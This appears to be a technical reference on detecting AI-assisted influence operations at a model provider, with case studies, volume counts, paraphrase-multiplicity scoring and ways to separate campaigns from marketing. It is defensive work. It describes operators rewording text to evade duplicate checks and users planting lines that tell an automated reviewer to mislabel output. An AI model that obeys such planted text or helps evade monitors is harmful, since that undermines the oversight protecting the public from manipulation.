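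It could also overstate the effect, because the researchers made sure every reader saw seven versions. Someone who sees one of the Fish Food tweets on X may never see another. For rewording to work through repetition, the same person has to see several variants, which is much more likely if ten comments sit under one newspaper story than if ten accounts post them to ten different audiences. The effect therefore depends on how concentrated the messages are as well as how many people they reach. A provider can sometimes tell that a batch will appear in one place, for example when the user pastes in a single post and asks for twenty replies to it.

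### A propaganda site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news site, with invented journalists, and was part of a Russian operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other outlets, chiefly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little more than the name of the source. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. The date is known because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one explaining that the article took a cynical tone about the US government and NATO.

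The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. It had slowed down in the two months just before, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as staff or budget, and the researchers cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of AI.

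The range of topics also appears to have widened. Wack and colleagues used software to estimate how each article's text was divided among 28 topics, then scored how evenly it was spread. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which they call almost double. The score measures the mix of topics within each article rather than the number of subjects the site covered, so a site with a hundred articles, each on a different subject, could score very low. The site's sources are better evidence, because they grew to include Fox News and translated Russian state media. So are the results of a separate classifier, which found more about guns, crime and international news. The increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

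The researchers tested persuasion on 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after it. Readers of both sets agreed more with an article's main point than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI let the operators produce more articles without making each one noticeably more or less persuasive.

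Most of these rewritten news articles were there to make DC Weekly look like a working news outlet, so that the invented stories it also carried would look like journalism. There were a dozen or more invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One of them, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

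A check for paraphrased messages would probably have missed the site, because the site rewrote many different articles once each, not one message many times. Request volume would have been a better clue, but the site's totals imply roughly 160 to 190 articles a day after the switch, which would be ordinary for an API customer. The instruction to take a cynical tone about NATO was more revealing, but a real opinion site could have given the same instruction.

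### Does distribution still limit influence operations?

If each message is about as persuasive as before, producing more messages helps only an operator who can get them read. Ben Nimmo, who designed the Breakout Scale and is now a principal investigator at OpenAI, considers getting them read the hard part. He said in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024) that operators with new technology still face "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". AI lets them write more and translate better, but it does not give them a credible way to reach an audience.

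OpenAI's later cases mostly support this view. The operators of an operation it named Nine Emdash Line generated many comments for several platforms, but often only their own accounts replied or reposted, and OpenAI placed the operation in Category Two. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns it described in June 2026 as Category One and Category Two, so Data Center Bandwagon, which was about electricity prices, was presumably the Category Two campaign. The Chinese "cyber special operations" had far more resources, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, according to status reports that a user asked ChatGPT to edit. When OpenAI searched for one of their hashtags, aimed at the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, it found only a few uses.

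OpenAI sells a text generator, so it benefits if people believe that text generators don't make influence operations succeed. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. One study of Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which relied on human writers, found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite that study in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They argue that the Russian campaign shows the limits of human labor. They also point out that its aims included spreading distrust, which a measure of opinions or turnout might miss. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memory. The accounts work towards a shared goal in varied language, adapt to how people respond, need little supervision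 and can operate on several platforms.

A swarm's accounts could build their own audience by finding and joining receptive communities and winning followers over months. They could also like each other's posts, which would make a view look popular and might lead a platform's ranking system to show it to more people. The operators could test thousands of versions against real engagement and keep those that worked. Once several communities seem to have reached the same view independently, people may adopt it because they think others hold it. Schroeder and colleagues say that whether these harms occur depends partly on how platforms rank posts and moderate accounts.

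Dash and colleagues tested two steps of this argument. Reworded messages made a false narrative seem more widely accepted, but they did not make readers believe it more, at least on average and within a few minutes. A swarm that spent months in a community might have more effect on belief, but a single survey can't show whether it would. The DC Weekly study has little bearing on this, because Wack and colleagues gave people the articles to read instead of measuring how the site reached readers.

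*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) concludes that the components of swarms are emerging but that wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms is unproven. It distinguishes these swarms from coordinated personas that people still direct, and most published cases fit the second description better. The business that ran over 100 political personas with Claude came closer to a fully autonomous swarm, since the model helped decide which posts each persona should like or answer, but the business was still working for clients.

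The strongest new evidence of AI persuasion comes from conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI was more persuasive than expert humans, and links this advantage to the amount of information the AI gave. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a restricted version, and the number of claims statistically accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact between conditions. A two-line comment is too short for 37 claims, so if swarms do become persuasive, it may be because their accounts talk to people at length. Counting paraphrases would not detect that at all.

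### How much a missed operation matters

The provider can be fairly sure that a wrongly limited customer loses work, but the harm from a missed operation varies far more. The studies suggest that a small batch of comments from accounts without an audience does little harm, and that identical comments would do nearly as much. Most of the benefit that operators get from rewording probably comes from evading the platforms' checks for duplicate posts, but the provider can't see how many more posts stay up as a result.

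A limit may also fail to stop the operation. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the same user later asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. One case doesn't show that refusals are useless, especially since this operation also had its own AI models. An operator with fewer resources might have given up.

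A provider should worry much more about a missed operation if it already has an audience, as Fish Food did, or if it runs a front that journalists might trust, as Dark Clark, which OpenAI rated highest, did. Harassment is also more serious than these experiments suggest, because they measured the effect on readers, not on the person attacked. Schroeder and colleagues warn that targets may withdraw from public life before anyone establishes that the abuse is coordinated.

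The number of variants does not show how much harm to expect in any of these cases. A provider that sees only a batch of similar comments therefore has good reason to accept some missed operations rather than limit many legitimate customers, but much less reason to ignore the batch. Nimmo also warned in 2024 that operations that have failed for years can suddenly break out if nobody is watching, which is a reason to have someone look at the account even if the provider lets it keep generating.

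## Counting messages and grouping paraphrases

A provider needs numbers to decide which suspicious accounts people should review first. Requests and tokens are the wrong units for finding comment operations, even though request volume looks like the easier signal to measure because providers already count both for billing.

### Choosing what to count

The number of requests an account sends is a poor guide to how much postable text it has obtained, because one request can ask for a hundred comments, and someone polishing a wedding speech can send a hundred requests about a single text.

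Counting tokens works no better, because short comments use so few of them. An operator running 20 fake accounts that each post 20 times a day (the quota in the Trolling Stone instructions) would need 400 comments a day. At 40 tokens each, that is 16,000 tokens, or about 12,000 words, roughly the length of an undergraduate dissertation.

Programmers use far more tokens. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of June 2026 traffic from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, containing 13 million sessions and 95 trillion tokens, or about 7.3 million tokens a session. The comment operation would need 15 months to use as many tokens as one average session. The comparison is a little inflated because much of a coding session consists of text that the model reads again at every step. But even if nine-tenths of the tokens were repeats, the remaining 730,000 would equal more than six weeks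 of comments.

Counting requests or hours doesn't help either. An operator who asked for ten comments at a time would need 40 requests for the day's 400, fewer than the nearly 60 calls to the model in the average Copilot session. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Counting finished messages separates these two kinds of use much better, because the operator obtains 400 a day and the programmer hardly any. A finished message is a text that someone could post or send as it is, such as a comment, a headline or an email. Code, summaries of uploaded files and answers to questions don't count.

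Software can sometimes read the number of messages requested from the request itself, as in the case that OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes. But people also write "a few more", and models sometimes return nine items when asked for ten, so the provider should also count the messages the model returned.

Revisions complicate the count. If a user asks for one comment and then asks six times for changes, the model has written seven texts, but the user probably wants only one. A provider can reasonably count a new version as a replacement when the user asks for a change, and as an additional message when the user asks for another comment. An operator could evade this rule by asking for "changes" and posting every version, so the provider should store the total both with and without revisions.

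### Choosing a period and a comparison

Every count needs a time window, because 400 messages in an hour is very different from 400 in a year. Calendar days are a poor choice, because an account that obtains 300 messages at 11 p.m. and 300 more at 1 a.m. would have a count of only 300 on each date. With a rolling 24-hour window, the count would reach 600.

A provider also needs longer windows than a social platform. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, in their tests on Telegram messages, looked for identical texts within one hour and similar texts within six. Those windows suit a platform, but a model provider sees only when a message was written, and an operator can write a whole week's comments on Monday morning. Keeping one count for the past day and another for the past 30 days would catch both the Monday batch and the operator who asks for a few comments every evening.

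The provider then has to decide what counts as a lot of messages. It could compare the account with its own past, for example by dividing this week's count by the median of the previous eight weeks. An account that usually obtains five messages a week and suddenly obtains 400 would stand out, but so would a legitimate account such as a garden centre writing its spring catalogue. An operator who obtained 400 messages a day from sign-up would not stand out, because the account would have no quieter past to compare with.

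The other option is to compare the account with similar customers. The provider should at least compare chat users with chat users and API customers with API customers. Percentiles work better here than averages, which a few very heavy users distort. If 99 accounts each obtain two messages a day and one obtains 5,000, the average is 52, far above what 99 of the 100 accounts obtain. A comparison with similar customers fails when the operator really is a similar customer, like the marketing company in the Philippines that OpenAI linked to comments supporting President Marcos.

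Both comparisons show which accounts write an unusual amount, but neither identifies influence operations. The volume count is most useful to a provider alongside other evidence, not as an alert on its own.

### How email systems count bulk

Mail systems have done this kind of counting since late 2000 with the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC). When a message arrives, the receiving system computes checksums, short numbers derived from the text, and reports them to a shared server. The server adds up the reports from all the receiving systems and returns the total. If the total is above a threshold the receiver has chosen, and the sender is not on the receiver's list of wanted senders, the receiver's software can log, discard or reject the message.

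The DCC uses "fuzzy" checksums, which are the same for two messages that differ only slightly. They ignore many personal greetings and much of the random text that spammers insert to make each copy unique. The developers have had to change the checksums as spam has changed. Because the checksums only catch light edits, they wouldn't match ten comments a model had written from scratch.

According to the documentation for the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC), users who ask how to stop false positives probably aren't seeing any. The system detects bulk mail, and a newsletter is bulk mail whether or not the reader signed up for it. The DCC also marked as bulk the millions of automatic replies that some internet providers sent to thank people for reporting spam. The receiver has to decide which bulk mail is welcome and list its senders.

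Gmail's rule is simpler. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours permanently becomes a bulk sender. Google adds up all messages sent from the same main domain, so a company that sends 2,500 from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain qualifies. Bulk senders must prove that their mail comes from the domain it names and make it easy to unsubscribe.

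Google measures whether people want a sender's mail separately from its volume, using the share of messages that recipients report as spam. It asks senders to keep that share below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Spam reports help distinguish a sender of a million wanted newsletters from a sender of a million scams, even though their volume is the same.

A model provider has no equivalent of the complaint rate. A reader who suspects that the Alder Bay nurse is not a nurse can report the comment to the newspaper but doesn't know which model wrote it, so the provider never hears about the report. The provider can therefore use only the half of Google's method that measures bulk.

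### Splitting and cleaning the messages

Measuring paraphrase multiplicity takes more work than measuring volume. The software first has to split the model's output into single messages. Ten comments usually arrive as a numbered list in one answer, often with an introductory sentence and a label before each comment, such as "Retired nurse:". An API customer may instead receive them as rows in a structured file, or one at a time from ten separate requests.

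The software then cleans each message by removing numbering, labels, punctuation, emoji, user names and links, and converting the text to lower case. It should store the removed material, because a label may name a persona and a shared link can connect messages whatever their wording. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that shared links identified campaign channels perfectly when the campaign's posts carried a link, but that the method was useless when they didn't.

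### Comparing the wording

A standard way to compare wording is to break each message into short overlapping sequences of words, called shingles, and count how many the two messages share. "The tram will push up our rents" contains six two-word shingles: "the tram", "tram will", "will push", "push up", "up our" and "our rents". "The tram will push up rents here" also contains six, four of which are the same. The Jaccard similarity of two messages is the number of shingles that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. Here it is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for messages with no shingles in common to 1 for identical messages.

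Comparing every message with every other is easy for one account but impractical for a provider's whole traffic. An account with 400 messages has 79,800 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. Leskovec (2025) calculates in the Stanford course *Mining Massive Datasets* that a million documents make about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to check at a million comparisons a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year.

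MinHash avoids this by replacing each message with a short list of numbers that can be used to estimate its Jaccard similarity to other messages. In principle, the method puts all the shingles in the collection into a random order and records which of each message's shingles comes first. The chance that two messages have the same first shingle equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because every shingle that occurs in either message is equally likely to come first, and the two messages agree exactly when the first of these shingles occurs in both. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each message a list of 100 entries, and the share of entries on which two lists agree estimates the Jaccard similarity.

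Banding then avoids comparing all the lists. The software cuts each list of 100 into 20 bands of five entries. Two messages become candidates for a proper comparison only if they agree on all five entries of at least one band. If their Jaccard similarity is *s*, they agree on a given band with probability *s*⁵, so they become candidates with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰. The formula gives these results:

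| Jaccard similarity | Chance that the pair becomes a candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

So this setting finds nearly all copies and lightly edited messages and almost never spends time on unrelated ones, but it treats paraphrases as unrelated. "My landlord is more excited about the tram than I am" shares one shingle, "the tram", with "The tram will push up our rents", which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.07. Checking every pair in full would not help, because the similarity really is that low. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which plagiarism checkers, which are essentially text-matching software, did not reliably identify machine-paraphrased text.

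Rewording tends to leave names in place. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested a method that compares words and word pairs, giving rare ones more weight. It ranked channels fairly well when a reworded campaign concerned an invented organisation with a distinctive name, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For vague claims without a name, the score fell to 0.74 to 0.80, and with only five campaign channels it was 0.63.

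Some operators don't reword everything they publish. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that posed as news outlets. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a collection from the ordinary French press. Comparing wording takes little computation and is worth doing, but it is unlikely to find operators who reword carefully.

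### Comparing the meaning

To group messages that share a point but not their words, the software needs embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures whether the two lists point in the same direction:

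cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their vector lengths. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 on the top and 5 × 5 = 25 on the bottom, so their cosine similarity is 0.96. Lists that point the same way score 1, and lists at right angles score 0.

The provider has to choose a similarity cut-off above which two messages count as making the same point. The right value depends on the embedding model. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used 0.85 with a small multilingual model. To filter out bad paraphrases of queries about images, *SPARTA* (2025) tried a range of cut-offs with a much larger model and found 0.8 and 0.825 about equally good. At 0.825, a third of the pairs above the cut-off were not paraphrases, and the results imply that about 15% of the real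 paraphrases fell below it. A provider would do better to have people label a few hundred pairs from its own traffic and set the cut-off from those.

The simplest way to group messages puts two in the same group whenever a chain of close pairs connects them, so a group can include messages with little in common. A complaint that the tram will raise rents might link to one about rents and noise, which might link to one about noise and sleeping babies. More careful methods find dense clusters and leave out isolated messages. Icard and colleagues used one of these, HDBSCAN, on their propaganda articles and 2,385 French newspaper articles from the same year. It grouped the texts by subject, and a few of the twenty largest groups had a fairly balanced mix of the two sources. A cluster shows that texts are similar, which can result from a news event as well as from a campaign.

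### A working score

The following score, which is specific to this reference and not an industry standard, combines these steps. Its cut-offs are starting points that a provider should adjust.

1. Take all the finished messages that an account obtained in the past seven days.
2. Wherever two of them have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 or more on two-word shingles, keep only the earlier one.
3. For each remaining message, count the messages, including itself, whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with its own.
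4. The multiplicity score is the largest of these counts.

The score is the size of the largest group of messages that are close in meaning but different in wording. Every message in the group has to be close to the same central message, so the group can't drift from one topic, such as rents, to another, such as babies. Step 2 removes near copies because the score is meant to count variants, but the number removed is also worth recording.

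Here is the score applied to two invented accounts. The property company's employee in Alder Bay asks for seven tweets against the tram:

- Every new tram stop in this town ends with a rent letter.
- My landlord is more excited about the tram than I am. Guess why.
- Tram comes, rents go up, we move out. That's the plan.
- Who can afford to live near the tram once it's built? Not us.
- Love paying extra rent so the brochure can say "near the tram".
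- The tram is a gift to landlords. Tenants get the bill.
- Two streets from the planned stop and my rent just went up £90.

A bicycle repair shop in the same town asks for fifteen headlines to test in its online advertising:

- Same-Day Bike Repair
- Your Bike Fixed Today
- Drop Off at 9, Ride Home at 5
- Bike Broken? Back by Tonight
- Fast Repairs for Any Bike
- We Fix Bikes While You Work
- Flat Tyre? Fixed by Teatime
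- No Waiting Weeks for a Repair
- Bike Repairs Done in a Day
- In This Morning, Out Tonight
- Today's Puncture, Fixed Today
- Ride Again This Evening
- Quick Bike Repair in Alder Bay
- Repairs Ready the Same Day
- Need Your Bike Back Today?

The Jaccard figures in the table are calculated from these texts. The cosine results are invented, because real ones would depend on the embedding model.

| | Seven tweets | Fifteen headlines |
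|---|---|---|
| Highest Jaccard similarity between any two | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Near copies removed | 0 | 0 |
| Central message | "The tram is a gift to landlords. Tenants get the bill." | "Bike Repairs Done in a Day" |
| Messages with a cosine of 0.80 or more to it | 7 | 13 |
| Multiplicity score | 7 | 13 |

The two headlines that miss the cut-off are "In This Morning, Out Tonight" and "Ride Again This Evening", neither of which mentions repairs or bicycles. Even without them, the shop scores nearly twice as high as the astroturfing campaign. A threshold of seven would flag both accounts, and a threshold of ten would flag only the shop.

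Dividing by the account's total output doesn't fix this. Antonakaki and Ioannidis made a similar adjustment on Telegram, where their first tests ranked large ordinary channels above the campaign because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts. Adjusting for how much each channel posted solved that problem. But a small shop that uses a model only for its advertising would have 13 similar messages out of 15, while the property company's employee may have a much lower ratio after spending the rest of the week asking for help with spreadsheets and emails. An operator can also lower the ratio by requesting filler.

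One account's tweets are in the voices of seven different people, while the other's headlines all advertise one shop. These features show what the messages are for, but the score doesn't include them because counting can't detect them. The score also covers only one account at a time.

### Where the grouping goes wrong

Embeddings are better at detecting that two messages share a topic than that they make the same point. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested this on pairs of sentences that use almost the same words. In some pairs the sentences mean the same thing, and in others they don't, as with "the landlord sued the tenant" and "the tenant sued the landlord". Cosine similarity from dedicated embedding models mostly scored between 0.55 and 0.65 at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and the best reached 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

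These pairs are deliberately difficult, and real message variants usually differ a lot in wording, so the results should be better for a comment campaign. But political messages can have similar wording and opposite meanings. "The tram will push up rents" and "the tram won't push up rents" are likely to have close embeddings, so a teacher who asks for five comments on each side of the debate could score ten. Deng found that the separate embeddings did better on pairs of questions that share a topic, which fits the idea that these embeddings mostly capture what a text is about.

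Deng got much better results from language models that read both sentences together. A simple classifier using such a model's internal state after it had read the pair scored 0.90 to 0.96 with models from three families. When Deng replaced the second sentence with a random one, the score fell to chance, so the model was using the relation between the two. Some commercial "reranker" models also read pairs, but they are trained to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and they did no better than embeddings.

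A provider can therefore use embeddings to propose groups and a model that reads messages in pairs to check them. Each member only needs to be compared with the central message, so a group of 400 needs 399 checks. Deng found that a fairly small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could learn to do these checks about as well as a larger one. Training the embedding model itself to make the distinction worked less well. It improved on the sentence pairs it had trained on but got worse on a different set.

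Ordinary writers who use the same sources also produce similar texts. When set to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet Telegram campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's meaning-based detector wrongly flagged about 17% of the real channels. It flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same government look coordinated because their texts are alike. A model provider should expect similar errors when local branches of a charity or candidates of one party ask for posts based on the same briefing.

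A further problem is that a provider's own model wrote all the text in its logs. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts of both ordinary and campaign channels. The simulated ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones do. The detector that had ranked reworded campaigns perfectly in the real data scored only about 0.6, and to catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

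The provider's situation is less extreme, because its customers ask for very different things, while the simulated channels all reacted to the same news. The simulated campaign channels were also harder to find because they posted more ordinary material. Even for a provider, though, a cut-off that works on text written by people may be too low for text written by a model, so borrowing one from a study of social media will probably produce groups that are too large.

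Translation causes both kinds of error. Multilingual embeddings place a sentence near its translation. This is useful because Antonakaki and Ioannidis found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as campaigns in one language, but it also means that a company translating one product description into twelve languages would get a score of twelve. Calculating a separate score for each language and storing the number of languages with it avoids this problem and keeps the link between the versions.

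Accuracy also varies between languages. With four models, Deng's method of reading pairs together scored 0.77 to 0.85 in Chinese, lower than in English. The paraphrases may also be worse in some languages. *PTEB* (2025), which tests embedding models on text that a language model has reworded, had people rate how well the rewording preserved the meaning. In French and Swahili, 84% of the pairs met the required level, compared with only 70% in Hausa. Variants that lose the original meaning are no longer grouped with the rest, so an operation in Hausa could get a lower score than the same operation in English.

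Very short texts are the hardest to group, and comment operations often use them. "No tram, thanks" and "No tram, please" mean the same thing, but each has only two shingles, so changing one word reduces their Jaccard similarity to 0.33. Each word also has more influence on the embedding of a short text, which PTEB suggests can distort the result. Similarly, the DCC's software can't compute fuzzy checksums for emails that are too small. A provider might reasonably exclude messages of fewer than five or six words from the score and count them only towards volume.

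### Reading the whole conversation

Many of these errors disappear if a language model reads the request as well as the answer. A reader who has seen the shop's request knows that "In This Morning, Out Tonight" is about bicycles. That reader can also tell whether a user who received seven texts was revising one comment or collecting seven, and whether ten comments on the tram were meant to argue one side or both. Similarity software can't make these distinctions because it compares the messages without the conversation around them.

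To get results it can count, the provider can have the model fill in a short form for each conversation. The form might record how many messages the user asked for and received, a one-sentence summary of their point, their language, and whether the user treated them as alternatives or meant to use them all. Software can then group the summaries, which are longer and plainer than the comments and should be easier to compare. This also helps to group replies to different posts.

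The model can then look for patterns across conversations. Anthropic developed a method of this kind, called hierarchical summarisation, to monitor a version of Claude that operates a computer. The method summarises individual interactions, then works from the summaries. Anthropic chose this approach because some behaviour looks harmless one step at a time. A request to click a button on a website could be part of testing the site or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers, and a monitor can't tell which from a single click. Nor can it tell from one request for a friendly comment about a landlord whether the comment is part of an influence operation.

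Icard and colleagues used a language model to search the propaganda articles for traces of the prompts behind them, which similarity scores can't detect, and it found traces on 50 of the 84 websites. One article ended with a ten-point checklist that included condemning President Macron, talking about Putin positively and making the text different while preserving its essence. That last instruction is close to a definition of a message variant, and a provider would see it in the prompt without comparing any texts. In this case there may have been no provider to see it, because the evidence points to open-weight models, mainly from the Llama 3 family.

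Reading everything this way would take a lot of compute. The average Copilot session contains millions of tokens, and a provider has little reason to search someone's code for comments about trams. It makes more sense to run the counts, which take little compute, on all accounts and have a model read only the conversations that produced a large group of variants. For API customers who send each request separately, the software first has to group the requests that share a template, or the model will read 400 seemingly unrelated conversations that each contain one comment.

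The reading model also has to treat the conversation as evidence, because the user may be trying to mislead it. A user can claim to be writing a novel, or paste in a sentence telling any automated reviewer to record the messages as drafts. The provider can limit the damage by keeping the software's plain counts alongside the form the model fills in. If the form records one draft and the software finds 40 separate comments, a person should read the conversation.

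## Telling influence operations from marketing, A/B tests and advocacy

The bicycle shop that outscored the property company had an ordinary reason to want fifteen headlines, since Google asks advertisers for them. In a responsive search ad, the advertiser supplies headlines and descriptions, and Google combines them differently for different people. Google's *About responsive search ads* sets a minimum of three headlines and two descriptions per ad and a maximum of fifteen headlines and four descriptions. It advises advertisers to write as many unique headlines as they can, then add variations, for instance with a different call to action. If an ad shows three headlines and two descriptions at a time, a full set allows 32,760 arrangements.

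Google also recommends at least two of these ads for each group of ads. It reports that advertisers who added a second ad got 6.6% more conversions (sales, sign-ups or other goals) at a similar cost, and that those who added a third got another 3.7%. These are Google's own figures from six days in August 2025, and Google makes money from ads. A shop that takes the advice will want up to 45 headlines and 12 descriptions for one service. Headlines are limited to 30 characters, so the shop will specify both a quantity and a short length in its request. OpenAI noticed the operators of Tech and Tariffs doing the same.

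Facebook and Instagram ads work in a similar way. Meta tells advertisers that more text options can help performance by reducing "creative fatigue", when people tire of seeing the same ad. Loomer, in *Up to 10 Primary Text Variations?*, found that one ad could have five main texts written by the advertiser and five more by Meta's AI, though he wasn't sure that ten was better than five.

### How an A/B test works

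An A/B test shows different versions of a message to different groups to see which works better. The bicycle shop could run one like this (the numbers are invented):

1. It picks two headlines. A is "Same-Day Bike Repair" and B is "Drop Off at 9, Ride Home at 5".
2. The ad system shows A to 5,000 people and B to another 5,000, choosing at random who sees which. Without the random choice, B might go mostly to commuters and win for that reason.
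3. The system counts clicks. A gets 150, or 3%, and B gets 200, or 4%.
4. The shop checks whether luck could explain the gap. Across both groups, 3.5% of people clicked. If the headlines were equally good, the gap between two groups of this size would typically be around √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)), or 0.37 percentage points. The real gap is 2.7 times that, and luck alone would produce one so large less than once in 100 tests.
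5. The shop keeps B and tests it against a new headline.

With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the shop would get 15 clicks from one group and 20 from the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 39% of the time. Tests therefore need many viewers. Showing each of the fifteen headlines to 5,000 people would take 75,000 viewers, which may be more than live in Alder Bay. Ad systems avoid this by concentrating on the combinations that look most promising.

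When a shop asks for fifteen headlines to test, a model provider usually sees only the request. The random split, the clicks and the decision all happen in the ad system, so the provider can't confirm that a test took place. It can still measure paraphrase multiplicity, the number of messages that make the same point, which is more useful here than total volume. An agency that writes fifteen headlines for each of ten clients obtains 150 messages, ten times the shop's volume, but its paraphrase multiplicity is about the same because no more than fifteen of them make the same point.

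### How common such requests are

Writing is one of the main uses of language models. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that 28.1% of the 1.58 million ChatGPT messages examined by OpenAI and a Harvard economist concerned writing. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so roughly 700 million a day would have concerned writing. The share is higher at work, at 40% of messages overall and 52% among managers, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*.

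More recent data support this. ChatGPT now has more than a billion users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among the three leading uses. In the first quarter of 2026, creating written and visual materials was the largest category of work on personal accounts, although OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that this category's share had been falling. These figures exclude accounts that companies buy for their staff, and they probably understate business use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). The excluded accounts are likely to include those of marketing departments.

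Figures for marketing alone are scarcer. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) lists marketing copy and business correspondence among the tasks people give Claude on weekdays and drop at weekends. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the share of Claude's API traffic used for sales and customer outreach, such as writing cold emails, at least doubled after November 2025. That share may still be small, and the sample behind Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covered a single week in February. Still, software that writes one sales email per prospect from a fixed template looks much like software that writes one comment per fake account.

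None of these figures counts requests for several versions of one message. A provider would need that count to predict how many innocent customers a check would flag, and would have to get it from its own logs.

Marketing isn't the only source of variants:

- **Translation.** A factory may need one safety notice in every language that its workers speak.
- **Customer service.** A parcel company may want 200 apologies for late deliveries, each fitted to a different complaint. They will be close in meaning, and the company signs all of them.
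- **Teaching.** About one in ten ChatGPT messages involves tutoring, by United Nations University's summary. A teacher might ask for eight letters about a tram from eight imaginary residents, so that pupils can look for the tricks of persuasion.
- **Research data.** Dash and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each of their conspiracy tweets ten times. Measured by paraphrase multiplicity, their account would have looked worse than most influence operations, and the same goes for anyone who generates fake campaigns to test a detector.

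### Letters to regulators

Advocacy groups have long sent officials thousands of near-identical letters from supporters who clicked a button. Some software firms now offer to word each letter differently, which makes legitimate advocacy look much like astroturfing.

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas water heaters and furnaces. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, traces the emails to CiviClick, a firm that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the firm and did not answer questions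 about who paid.

The evidence does not fully support that article's headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in the campaign, while confirming that the firm sells AI tools for personalising messages. If the firm's account is right, it contacted more than half a million people and about 4% of them sent an email, which would make the campaign an ordinary petition drive.

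To check, the agency's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. This is weak evidence, because even if the five were a random sample, the share of people named on the emails who knew nothing about them could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Other details look worse for the campaign. Several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

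A smaller campaign near San Francisco left better evidence of false senders. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent the Bay Area Air District at least 85 letters about its rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned against the rule, but the council would not say what the money was for, so it may be unrelated to the letters. Takemura identifies the firm behind the Bay Area emails as Speak4 and reports that ten people listed as senders said they had sent nothing. A model provider would be unlikely to notice a campaign of 85 letters.

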